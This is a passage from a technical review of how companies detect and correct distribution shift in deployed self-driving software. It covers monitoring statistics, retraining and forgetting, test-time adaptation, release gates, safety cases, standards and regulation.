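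A monitor's scores are more closely related to model performance when the monitor uses better features. Keser and colleagues took models trained on Cityscapes to label each pixel of a street scene and tested them on images from India. For one model, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged 43.6%. It rose to 49.4% on the quarter of images that the foundation-model monitor rated as most familiar, but this gain of about six points required discarding three-quarters of the data.

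### The burden of false alarms

At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal frames raises 36 false alarms an hour. The thresholds in the Keser and colleagues table reject 5% of familiar images, which would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. If a real danger arises once in 100 hours and the monitor always detects it, a rate of 0.1% produces 3,600 false alarms for every true one. A car that stopped at each alarm would be unusable, and its stops would create new dangers.

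False alarms tend to occur in runs, so 36 flagged frames could all come from one dark underpass that takes 3.6 seconds to cross. Engineers can filter out brief glitches by requiring the signal to last, for example, 20 frames in a row. However, this delays every true alarm by two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m, and an underpass that takes longer than two seconds to cross can still cause a false alarm.

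*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats shift detection as a trade-off between the average time until a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. Raising the alarm threshold increases both. A company can accept a longer delay when it monitors a whole fleet for gradual changes, such as the spread of a new type of scooter, than when a car has to decide whether to brake.

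### Learning from delayed outcomes

A car can check some of its predictions within seconds. If it predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds, it can measure its error three seconds later. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring* uses a lasting change in these errors to detect a shift. This can even reveal some cases of concept drift. For instance, after a ban on right turns on red, the car may keep predicting that the drivers ahead will turn, and its errors will rise although the images look normal. However, these errors measure how well the car predicts other road users' movements, and do not directly measure how safely it drives.

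People can also label a small sample of recordings. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. Suppose a large offline model labels 100,000 frames, and the car's pedestrian detector is wrong in 2.0% of them according to those labels. People and the offline model then both label 500 other frames, where the detector's error rate is 5.0% by the human labels and 2.2% by the automatic ones. The automatic labels understate the error rate by 2.8 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the larger set is 2.0 + 2.8 = 4.8%. Without any human labels, monitoring depends on the deployed model's confidence being well calibrated, and a shift can break that calibration.

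The most direct evidence is the rate of actual incidents, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose a company expects one incident per million miles and wants to know if the rate has doubled. In 10 million miles, it expects 10 incidents at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If incidents are independent and the company raises an alarm at 16 or more, the Poisson distribution gives

P(N ≥ 16 | 10 expected) ≈ 5%,

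P(N ≥ 16 | 20 expected) ≈ 84%.

The test therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting a doubling. For an incident expected once per 100 million miles, the same test needs a billion miles. At Waymo's recent pace of about 51 million miles a quarter, driving 10 million miles takes less than three weeks, while driving a billion takes about five years.

Repeating the test also adds false alarms. A company that applies it to 12 batches of 10 million miles has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes. With a running score called a cumulative sum, the company doesn't have to wait for a batch to end. In this example, each incident adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the score and each million miles subtracts 1, but never takes it below zero. The score tends to stay low at the old rate and to rise by about 0.39 per million miles if the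 rate doubles. If the company checks the score every million miles and raises an alarm at 4.6, false alarms are on average at least about 100 million miles apart, and the company detects a doubling after roughly 12 million miles.

A total count can hide a change that affects only some conditions. In the earlier fleet example, if the incident rate in heavy rain at night doubles, the overall rate rises only from 0.59 to 0.69 per million miles. Detecting that rise with the same reliability would take about 440 million miles. If the company counts incidents in heavy rain at night separately, it needs 2 million miles in those conditions, which the fleet accumulates over 100 million miles of total driving.

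More frequent events, such as hard braking or requests for remote help, give faster results. If an event happens once per 10,000 miles, the test for a doubling needs only 100,000 miles. But the frequency of these events can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. An update that makes the cars brake earlier and more gently could halve the number of hard stops without preventing any crashes. Still, counting entries into closed lanes would have shown the problem behind Waymo's freeway recalls, which did not appear in its crash record.

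## Correcting for a shift

Once a company knows that conditions have changed, it can keep its cars out of the new conditions, retrain the software for them, or use test-time adaptation, in which the software adjusts its own parameters as it drives.

| Response | Data it needs | Time to take effect | What the company must validate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict driving | Enough to recognise the dangerous conditions | Hours to days | Whether the cars recognise the limit and leave safely, and how well they drive on the routes they use instead |
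| Retrain | Labelled recordings or a simulation of the new conditions, plus old examples | Weeks to months | The whole new version, in old conditions as well as new ones |
| Adapt while driving | Unlabelled live inputs | Less than a second to minutes | The rule that changes the parameters, and the models it can produce |

### Keeping the cars away

A restriction can reach a whole fleet in a day, as Waymo's did after the April flood, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo's software update for construction zones did not reach the first cars until 29 days after the Bay Area entries in May, and the last ones until 42 days after.

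A restriction leaves the software unchanged, so old results for the remaining conditions still apply. In the earlier example of a city where heavy rain at night makes up 20% of the miles, the fleet has 1.4 incidents per million miles. If the cars stop driving in those conditions, the rate falls to 0.5. If they fail to recognise a tenth of the rainy miles and drive them anyway, it is

(0.80 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5)/0.82 ≈ 0.61 per million miles.

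The company therefore has to test how reliably its cars recognise the forbidden conditions, and what the cars do if rain starts halfway through a trip.

An assessment of closing a road to automated cars also has to consider where the cars will go instead. Suppose they have 0.3 incidents per million miles on a ten-mile freeway trip, and 0.5 on the alternative route, which is 14 miles of city streets. Closing the freeway to them raises the rate from 3 to 7 incidents per million trips, though it may still be the right decision if the freeway incidents are far more severe.

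Some restrictions can deal with a change in how a vehicle should respond to a situation. When a city bans right turns on red, the company can within a day forbid its vehicles to make them there, without any new recordings.

A fleet that avoids floods collects no data about them unless the company sends cars with human drivers. Without that data, the company must either keep the restriction or lift it with little new evidence. When Waymo stopped driving on freeways in November, it could keep the rest of its service running because it offered freeway rides in only five areas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists them as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

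### Choosing which recordings to learn from

A fleet records far more than a company can upload and label, so retraining starts with a choice of recordings. Zhu and Yoon (2025), in *FRAMESCOPE*, make this choice inside the car. Their method gives each camera frame x a score

v(x) = −K(x) − D(x),

and keeps the frames with the highest scores. K uses the detector's gradients, which measure how its output would respond to changes in its parameters, over short runs of neighbouring frames. D is the distance between the frame's features and those of a sample from the target conditions.

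Researchers trained a small object detector on Waymo's public recordings, then updated it six times with dashcam videos from BDD100K. In one test, they arranged the videos by place, from highways to city streets and car parks. For each update, the method selected 10% of about 6,000 frames, which a larger model in the cloud then labelled. The car uploaded 1.5 GB per update instead of 15.5 GB.

After six updates, the detector's average precision for cars was 0.529 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.476 for random selection and 0.504 for choosing frames in which objects appeared or disappeared. With the videos arranged by weather, the lead over the best alternative was only 0.010. In the test arranged by time of day, precision was lower with the selected tenth of the frames (0.494) than with all of them (0.552).

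It is unclear why the method works. Zhu and Yoon say a weight inside K makes it favour frames in which the scene is changing quickly. But their formula multiplies by this weight and then divides by it, so the weight has no effect on the score. Either the program differs from the formula or the gain has another source.

The method could also miss unexpected hazards, which a safety engineer most wants to find, because D lowers the score of frames that look unlike the target sample. The labels come from a larger model, so the car's detector learns that model's mistakes. If the larger model fails to detect a new kind of scooter, selecting more frames with scooters won't help the detector recognize it.

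### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Engineers usually handle a change by fine-tuning the old model, which means continuing its training on new data. They rarely train a new one from scratch. The same parameters encode old and new skills, so training on the new data can damage the old skills, a problem researchers call forgetting.

Diehl, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *LoRD*, measured it with a planner trained on recordings from Boston and Pittsburgh. They fine-tuned the planner on data from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested it on 80 simulated scenarios from each side of the move. They also tried adding a small correction to the output of the planner's final stage:

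new output = old output + BAz.

Here z is the planner's internal description of the scene. The matrix A reduces it to a few numbers, and B turns these into a correction, which is zero at the start of fine-tuning. This low-rank residual decoder (LoRD) increased the number of parameters by only 0.09%.

The table gives the average position error in the open-loop test and the closed-loop driving score, which runs from 0 to 1. The last column is calculated from the averages that Diehl and colleagues report.

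| Version | Singapore, open-loop error (m) | Singapore, closed-loop score | Boston and Pittsburgh, closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.32 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Fine-tuned on Singapore | 2.53 | 0.667 | 0.555 |
| LoRD, Singapore data | 2.42 | 0.655 | 0.557 |
| LoRD, old and new data | 2.37 | 0.708 | 0.718 |
| Fine-tuned on Singapore, with extra training measures | 2.54 | 0.703 | 0.701 |
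| LoRD, Singapore data, with extra training measures | 2.54 | 0.759 | 0.697 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the planner's paths were more like those of Singapore's drivers, but the planner drove worse both in Singapore and in the old cities. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the Singapore data were too easy. The scenes had fewer vehicles, and these were farther away and slower, so the planner could predict the human driver's path by continuing the car's past motion and ignoring other traffic. To address this, they also reward progress, penalise collisions and hide the car's past motion in some training examples.

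Only the version with LoRD and these measures beat the original planner in Singapore. It led by 0.019, and by 0.059 when the simulated traffic reacted to the car, but neither figure has an uncertainty interval. The same version's score fell by 0.079 in the old cities. LoRD alone did not prevent forgetting, probably because the researchers let the original parameters change along with the correction. Mixing old recordings into the new ones recovered most of the loss. In a separate prediction test on German motorways, the best mixture had one old example for every four new ones.

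A company could avoid forgetting by keeping a separate version for each country. But it would then have to validate and maintain every version, and fix the same defect in each.

### Seven updates in a row

A deployed planner receives many updates, each building on the last. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested such a sequence on two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which receive the positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. They divided nuPlan recordings into seven groups of scenarios, such as following a lead vehicle or waiting for pedestrians, and trained each planner on one group after another.

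They compared four ways of updating:

- full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters
- adapters, which are small added layers that learn while the original parameters stay fixed
- adapters with replay, which also trains on 512 stored examples from each earlier group
- adapters with projection, which removes the parts of an update most likely to disturb earlier groups

Each method ran twice in the same order with different random seeds, and once in reverse order. With two planners, that makes 24 core runs. The table gives the closed-loop scores after the last update, averaged over 56 scenarios from the seven groups.

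| Planner and method | First order | First order, second seed | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF, deployed version** | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.289 | 0.364 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.321 | 0.454 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.482 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 0.367 | 0.510 |
| **Diffusion Planner, deployed version** | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
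| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 |

PlanTF's closed-loop score fell in all 12 runs, but its open-loop error was lower than the deployed version's in six of them. With replay in the first run, for example, the open-loop error fell from 3.56 to 3.03 m while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

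No core update measurably beat the deployed planner in closed loop. A few Diffusion Planner scores were slightly higher, but well within the uncertainty. With 56 scenarios, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17, so it could have missed a real gain. Li and colleagues therefore tested the final versions from the first run of each method on 630 scenarios. All eight scored below the deployed planner, including Diffusion Planner with replay (0.820 against 0.851). In additional runs with another kind of small update, several versions scored higher than the deployed one, but by at most 0.035, which is also too little to distinguish from chance.

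Forgetting explains only part of this. Li and colleagues split the total change into two parts:

total change = change by the time each group is learned + (6/7) × average later change.

The factor is 6/7 because the last of the seven groups has no later updates. Averaged over the 12 PlanTF runs, the score had changed by −0.130 by the time each group was learned, and the average later change was −0.007. PlanTF was already driving worse than the deployed version on a group just after training on it. The usual measure of forgetting starts at that point, so it would have shown almost no problem. Training on all seven groups at once raised PlanTF's score after full fine-tuning from 0.258 to 0.480, still below the original 0.528.

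Li and colleagues grouped existing recordings by scenario type rather than chronologically, so the experiment does not measure how a planner copes with a changing city. The group names are also unreliable. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training examples carry the scenario label the group is named after, and the group for picking up and dropping off passengers contains only car-park scenes in training. The core runs all use one basic training recipe, which imitates recorded drivers. A company that trained in closed loop on carefully selected failures might do better.

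### What replay preserved

Replay helped Diffusion Planner the most. With adapters alone, the most damaging group, labelled "stationary", raised the average position error on the other six groups by 8.2 m when it came last. Replay removed about 99% of this increase. The deployed planner had passed 48 of the 56 scenarios, meaning it made reasonable progress without causing a collision, leaving the road or driving the wrong way. After the first run, the version with adapters alone failed 28 of those 48, while the version with replay failed one of them and passed two that the deployed planner had failed.

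PlanTF benefited less. Of the 32 scenarios it had passed before the updates, it failed 12 afterwards with adapters alone and 9 with replay. Replay reduced its open-loop forgetting from 1.9 m to 0.05 m, but could not undo the harm that occurred while the model was learning each group.

Replay also protects only the kinds of driving that have been stored. Li and colleagues kept an eighth group, of high-speed driving, out of both the updates and the replay memory. Diffusion Planner's error on this group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 m with replay, though part of the rise may come from a switch from averaged to unaveraged parameters at the start. If a company stores examples only from recent updates, its planner could lose skills from the original training in the same way.

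The order of the updates matters too. When "stationary" came first, the replay memory was still empty, and performance collapsed both with and without replay. The next update largely restored it. The temporary drop makes little difference to the final score in a research benchmark, but a company might have released the version from before that next update.

Choosing what to replay is harder when conditions recur. Zhu and Yoon make old examples 30% of each training set and favour recent ones by multiplying each example's weight by a fixed factor (0.7 in their worked example) after every update. If a company updated its model monthly for a year with this factor, the oldest month would supply only about 0.6% of the replayed examples. If that month was in winter, the model would be trained on few of its examples just before winter returned.

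### Preparing for a city without local drivers' data

Fine-tuning for a new city normally requires recordings of people driving there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* presents NOMAD, a method that trains with only the city's lane map and general facts such as speed limits and traffic density.

It begins with a model that imitates drivers in Boston. A program places simulated cars on the map of Singapore and gives each one a destination, and copies of the model control all of them. A car gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The model practises for a billion steps, which takes 72 hours of computing on one graphics processor, while maximising

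expected reward − 0.08 × D_KL(π₀ ‖ π).

D_KL measures how far the new model π has moved from the Boston model π₀. It is large when the new model gives very low probability to actions that were likely under the Boston model. Without this term and the Boston starting point, the simulated cars reached their destinations but drove much less like people.

In nine-second tests in Singapore, the Boston model reached its destination 42% of the time, and the adapted versions did so 87% to 94% of the time. A model trained to imitate 3,200 recorded scenarios from Singapore reached it only 55% of the time, though more data would probably have improved it. Training on Boston's map instead of Singapore's helped much less, so much of the improvement came from using the local map.

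Most of the gain came from staying on the road. The car left the road in 0.9% of attempts, down from 36.0%, and collided in 0.7%, down from 3.9%. If every attempt lasted nine seconds, that collision rate would mean about one collision per 21 minutes of driving, so the model is very far from ready for real streets.

The test was also favourable to the model in some ways. The model received the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, and in the main results it controlled every moving vehicle, so it mostly met drivers like itself. Incomplete maps caused problems around kerbside parking and unmapped access roads. The researchers say that real use would need further validation. That validation would need local data, although the training did not. The researchers used recordings of Singapore's drivers to measure how realistic the model's driving was.

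### Adapting while the car drives

Retraining cannot help a car that enters thick fog this afternoon. Test-time adaptation tries to, by changing the model's parameters in operation, using unlabelled inputs. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* introduces such a method, P2-TTA, for end-to-end models. After each camera frame, it tries to reduce the loss

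L = L_perception + λ L_planning,

with λ set to 1 in most tests.

The perception part measures how unsure the model is about what it detects. If the model gives a probability q that an object is present, the uncertainty is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

If the model gives a detection probability q, the entropy of that detection is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.06 at q = 0.99. Entropy minimization changes the model's parameters to lower the average entropy over all detections, which can move a probability towards either 0 or 1. If fog has reduced the probability of a real cyclist to 0.4, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to move that probability towards 0, which removes the cyclist from the detections.

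The planning part gives the method some contact with reality. It takes the previous frame, asks where the model would have planned for the car to be now, and compares this with where the car is:

L_planning = ‖planned position − observed position‖².

P2-TTA changes only the scales and offsets in selected normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a steady range. In UniAD, one of the models tested, that is 30,208 of about 132 million parameters, or 0.02%. (The paper's text gives an average of 0.11% across models, but its own counts imply 0.011%.)

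Two safeguards limit each parameter change. First, the method keeps a slowly moving average of the parameter values and clips every new value to within 0.005 of it. Second, it repeats the planning comparison for the previous frame with both the old and the new parameters, and keeps the new ones only if they bring the planned position closer to the observed one. The whole process takes about 20 milliseconds a frame on average on data-centre hardware.

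### How much P2-TTA recovered

The researchers added strong artificial noise to camera images from nuScenes and measured recovery, the share of the resulting performance loss that adaptation reversed. For UniAD, the noise raised the average position error from 0.94 to 1.38 m, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25 m, a recovery of about 30%. The noise also raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.72%.

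Across six models, the average recovery was 36.4% for position error and 30.0% for collisions. CoIRL-AD raised the position-error average considerably by recovering 95% of its added error, although the noise had added only about 0.02 m. The other five models averaged 25%. On NAVSIM, where the method could make only one adjustment before each plan, seven models recovered an average of 9.3% of their lost PDMS.

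Position recovery averaged 57.6% with artificial fog and 26.0% with snow. But the method depends on knowing where the car is. When the researchers combined blurred images with large errors in the car's measured position and heading, UniAD's position recovery fell to almost zero.

They also tried adaptation on the Boston-trained SparseDrive described earlier, which had a position error of 0.61 m and a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston.

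| Singapore district | Position error before (m) | Position error after (m) | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Adaptation helped in every district, but most of the gap in position error remained. The error was still about 1.5 to 2 times Boston's, and the collision rate was at least six times Boston's.

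These tests used recordings, not a vehicle under the model's control, which matters more than usual because of the planning loss. Suppose fog makes the model plan a path half a metre too far to the left. In a recording, the human driver stayed in the lane, so the half-metre gap shows which way to correct the model. A car under the model's control would follow the plan, so the planned and observed positions would agree and the planning loss would provide little evidence of the mistake.

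The only closed-loop evidence comes from ten simulated routes with noisy images. After adaptation, the driving score rose for all five models, and the share of routes with a collision fell for three of them (for TransFuser++, from 70% to 40%). It stayed at 70% and 80% for the other two. With only ten routes, a collision on one more route raises that share by ten percentage points. Where the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the one with the best driving score after adaptation.

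### Is it still the model that passed the tests?

An adapted model f′ has the same problem as any software update, because the existing test results are for the old model, f. After retraining, though, the company can test f′ before any passenger rides with it.

P2-TTA's limit of 0.005 does not guarantee that parameters stay close to their original values, because it applies to the distance from a moving average. The average gives the newest value a weight of 0.2, so it can move by 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 per frame. After 1,000 frames in the same direction, or 100 seconds at ten frames a second, a parameter could be about 1.0 away from its original value. For comparison, normalisation scales usually start training at 1. In the nuScenes tests, the researchers kept the drift small by resetting the parameters after each scene of about 20 seconds.

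A company could instead clip the parameters around their original values, which would impose a permanent limit. But a limit on parameters is not a limit on behaviour. If the probability of a cyclist is just above the threshold for braking, a tiny change can push it below. What matters for safety is d, the share of situations in which one version fails and the other does not, because

|R(f′) − R(f)| ≤ d.

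Nobody can read d off the size of the parameter change. It has to come from tests.

The acceptance check is a very small test of this kind. It uses one recent moment and tests only whether the planned position was closer to the observed one. It does help, because without it UniAD's collision rate under noise was 0.96%, slightly worse than with no adaptation. But a change can pass the check and still make the car worse at detecting pedestrians if there was no pedestrian in the last frame.

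Retrained models can go through a stricter release gate, a set of tests that every new version must pass before it reaches the fleet. In the work by Li and colleagues, a gate that approved any PlanTF update with a lower open-loop error would have released six of the 12 final versions, all of which drove worse in closed loop. The researchers recommend basing release decisions on closed-loop results, always comparing new versions with the deployed one, and using open-loop error only to detect a collapse.

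An average score can hide new failures. Across the 12 runs, PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117 between learning each group and the end of the updates. The total rose by only one, but about a fifth of the 576 results had gone from pass to fail. Some of this is chance, since two versions trained with different random seeds disagreed on between 4 and 13 of 56 scenarios. Still, a company should look at each new failure, because a car that merges better but no longer yields to pedestrians may have the same score as before.

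A gate also needs enough scenarios. By the failure-free formula, a new version must complete about 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. If each lasts 20 seconds, that is about 17 hours of simulated driving, which many computers running in parallel can finish quickly. But if a model changes several times a second, the tested version would be out of date long before the tests ended.

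For test-time adaptation, the company would have to validate the original model and the update rule as a single system. It could run this system through many long sequences of fog, glare and faulty sensors, and count the failures. Frequent resets make this more manageable, because the model's state then depends only on the last 20 seconds or so rather than on everything the car has encountered since it left the depot. The company could also prepare a few sets of parameters in advance, such as one for fog and one for snow, put each through the release gate, and let the car switch between them. The car could no longer adapt to unforeseen conditions, but it would never drive with untested parameters.

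Retraining inside the car raises the same difficulty, but more slowly. Zhu and Yoon propose that each vehicle update its own detector when idle, so that new models don't have to be sent to the fleet. A thousand robotaxis would then have a thousand different detectors, and a million miles driven by the fleet would provide, on average, only a thousand miles of evidence about each. If the cars instead sent their selected frames to the company, it could train one new version, test it once and pool the miles from every car that ran it.

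## Keeping the safety case valid after release

Roads keep changing after a version passes its release gate, and the safety evidence becomes outdated, so the company needs to know which safety claims a particular change undermines. It can find out only if its safety case records the assumptions that connect the test data to the claims.

### One assumption, from data to action

Suppose the robotaxi's safety case claims that the car stays out of closed freeway ramps. This claim rests on the assumption that the software recognises closed ramps. To be testable, the assumption must specify an acceptable miss rate and the conditions in which it applies. For example, it could state that version 12 of the software misses at most 1 in 1,000 closed ramps on the first city's freeways. The table follows this assumption through the safety case, using invented numbers.

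| Step | Entry in the safety case |
|---|---|
| Dataset requirement | 3,000 test approaches to closed ramps, by day and night, with cones, signs, barriers or police vehicles, and no ramp that also appears in the training data |
| Test | No missed closures in the 3,000 approaches |
| Field indicator | Closures that cars entered, as a share of the closed ramps they approached |
| Threshold | Five closures entered in a month with 2,000 approaches |
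| Action after any entry | Block that ramp for the whole fleet the same day and review the recording |
| Action at the threshold | Stop freeway driving until engineers have reviewed the claim |

A run of 3,000 independent approaches without a miss supports the 1 in 1,000 limit with 95% confidence, according to the failure-free formula. If every miss led to an entry, a fleet exactly at that limit would enter an average of two closures a month and would reach the threshold of five by chance about once in 19 months. The chance of reaching the threshold in any one month would be 37% if the rate doubled and 97% if it rose fivefold.

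The indicator counts closures rather than cars, because three cars that enter the same closed ramp probably share one cause. The company also needs a list of closures from another source, such as the road authority. A car doesn't log a closure it fails to recognise, so the fleet's own records would leave out the most important cases.

Some changes should prompt a review before any car enters a closed ramp. If the road authority introduces a new closure sign, the dataset requirement no longer covers every way ramps are closed. If version 13 of the software replaces version 12, the test result applies only to the old version. In either case, engineers can trace the links from the affected assumption up to every claim that depends on it. A claim about closed lanes may use the same detector and also need review, while a claim about parking may be unaffected.

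### What the standards ask

Three documents set out how a company should manage such assumptions. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without any part failing, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in glare. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts existing safety standards to machine learning. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an autonomous vehicle. The table summarises their requirements.

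| Document | Data | Field monitoring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Evidence that tests cover the known hazardous scenarios and that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low | A process for finding new hazards in operation | A new risk assessment when field data reveal a hazard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for each dataset, including completeness and the independence of test data from training data | Checks that the AI system still meets its safety requirements | New evidence for a changed model or dataset |
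| UL 4600 | An argument that the data cover the design domain and that test data are independent | Indicators tied to claims in the safety case | An analysis of how each change affects the safety case |

All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. UL 4600 grades its provisions on four levels, from mandatory to recommended, and also requires an independent assessment. It uses the term "safety performance indicator" for an indicator with a threshold, like the one for closed ramps, but the company chooses the threshold.

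None of the documents sets a general threshold for completeness or acceptable shift. ISO 21448 suggests dividing a risk target for the whole vehicle into targets for its components, but *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this division has already been made. A company could therefore follow both documents and still have no agreed way to arrive at the figure of 1 in 1,000.

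### Hazards in the dataset's life cycle

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm tried to make the requirements for data more concrete with a framework based on ISO/PAS 8800. The framework covers a dataset's whole life, from collection and annotation to curation and maintenance. It links each safety requirement for the AI to measurable properties of the data and to evidence that the data have them.

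Some of these requirements concern labels, such as a minimum number of different traffic lights, or a note of which lane each light controls. Others concern driving conditions, such as the distance driven in each country, the weather and the lighting. Abbaspour and colleagues treat data collection as a series of decisions about where to drive next, aiming to meet as many outstanding requirements as possible in the fewest kilometres.

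The framework also uses hazard analysis, which traces how a fault in the data could lead to dangerous driving and then derives a requirement to prevent it. For closed ramps, this analysis might produce the following entries.

| Stage | Possible fault | Effect on the model | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drivers of the recording cars avoid roadworks | It trains on few closures | Plan drives from the road authority's list of closures |
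| Annotation | Labellers mark the cones but not the blocked ramp | It learns to react to cones alone | Label the blocked path as well as the objects |
| Curation | Software deletes dark images as near-duplicates | It misses closures at night | Recount the closures in each condition after every deletion |
| Maintenance | The dataset contains only the old closure sign | It misses ramps with the new sign | Review the dataset whenever sign designs change |

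The maintenance entry differs from the others because the fault can appear even if nobody changes the dataset. The company therefore needs someone to watch for changes in the world as well as errors in its files.

### One approval or a repeated loop

Engineers have traditionally organised this kind of work with the V-model. On the left side of the V, they divide the vehicle's requirements among its parts. They build the parts at the bottom, then test them on the right side, from single components up to the complete vehicle. If approval comes once, at the top right, the process has no built-in step for updating the data requirements when a new closure sign appears after that.

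Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, propose an iterative V-model that includes real and synthetic data in development. It allows developers to refine the system continuously, so they can repeat the V-model's steps in response to experience on the road. The proposal is a general process and leaves the safety argument to its users.

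They compare it with two companies' methods. Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until release, then checks them against the cars' performance on the road. Tesla runs new networks in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where the network makes predictions but does not control the car. More than 200 triggers detect possible errors and select recordings for labelling and retraining. Ullrich and colleagues note that Tesla doesn't explain how it argues that a network is safe enough to move from shadow mode to driving. Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, so it can't show how a situation would have developed if the network had been in control.

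A single approval lets an outside assessor examine one fixed version in depth, and everyone knows what the assessor approved. With frequent updates, each change may look harmless while nobody examines their combined effect. But a single approval can't keep the evidence current. A company can get much of the benefit of both approaches by freezing each release and taking it through the whole right side of the V, including comparisons with the version already on the road.

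In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose updating part of the safety argument while the car drives, because a fixed argument can quickly become obsolete. For a self-parking car, they feed live measurements of conditions such as fog and light into a probability model, which estimates how far to trust the car's object detector at that moment.

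They also suggest learning the limits of the design domain from simulated drives, and their example shows why people should check the result. At higher speeds in heavy rain, one pair of learned rules places visibility of up to about 2.6 km inside the domain but better visibility, up to 4.8 km, outside it. There is no obvious safety reason to let the car drive only when visibility is worse, so this pattern is probably an accident of the simulated sample.

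### BMW's account of its field monitoring

Werling and colleagues describe the safety process behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Level 3 means that the car drives itself in limited conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. Werling works for BMW and his co-authors work for two engineering consultancies and the Technical University of Munich, so this is essentially the company's own account.

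BMW's risk assessment found that frequent minimal risk manoeuvres, in which a car brings itself to a safe stop, are relevant to safety. A dedicated team therefore works around the clock to analyse every such manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If the manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, BMW uses set criteria to decide whether to shut the system down there immediately.

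This arrangement can catch a local change, such as new roadworks that the cars can't interpret, before anyone crashes. It is less suited to catching failures in which the car keeps driving without detecting a problem. A car that doesn't recognise a closed ramp would not stop for it, so the failure would not appear in the team's data.

Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within expected norms, but when they describe the monitoring, they do not say how many manoeuvres it covered, what threshold triggers a shutdown or how many shutdowns occurred. They also warn that they simplified some examples for clarity. Their description shows what kind of monitoring BMW considers appropriate, but outsiders cannot use it to judge how well the monitoring works.

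Another of their examples shows how a change in conditions can undermine a safety argument without showing up clearly in the performance of any one part. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. From these counts, Werling and colleagues estimate miss probabilities of p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss is

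p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to give the same estimate, a hundred times as many. The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis. Suppose winter road spray blinds two of the sensors together in 1 of 10,000 encounters. Each of those sensors' miss rates rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but the system's failure probability becomes about ten times as high. The field indicator for this assumption should count joint misses, because the separate miss rates would hardly change.

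### Legal duties after release

A company's legal duties depend on where it operates. In most of the world outside the United States, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it is sold. UN regulations let countries that have joined a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals.

The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving reported. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members of the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation, UN Regulation 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

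Regulation 185 will require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after release, according to UN News (2026). *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, Connected Automated Driving's summary of the draft, adds that manufacturers must report "critical and significant" occurrences and equip vehicles to record safety data. The regulation relies more on these processes and the safety case than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

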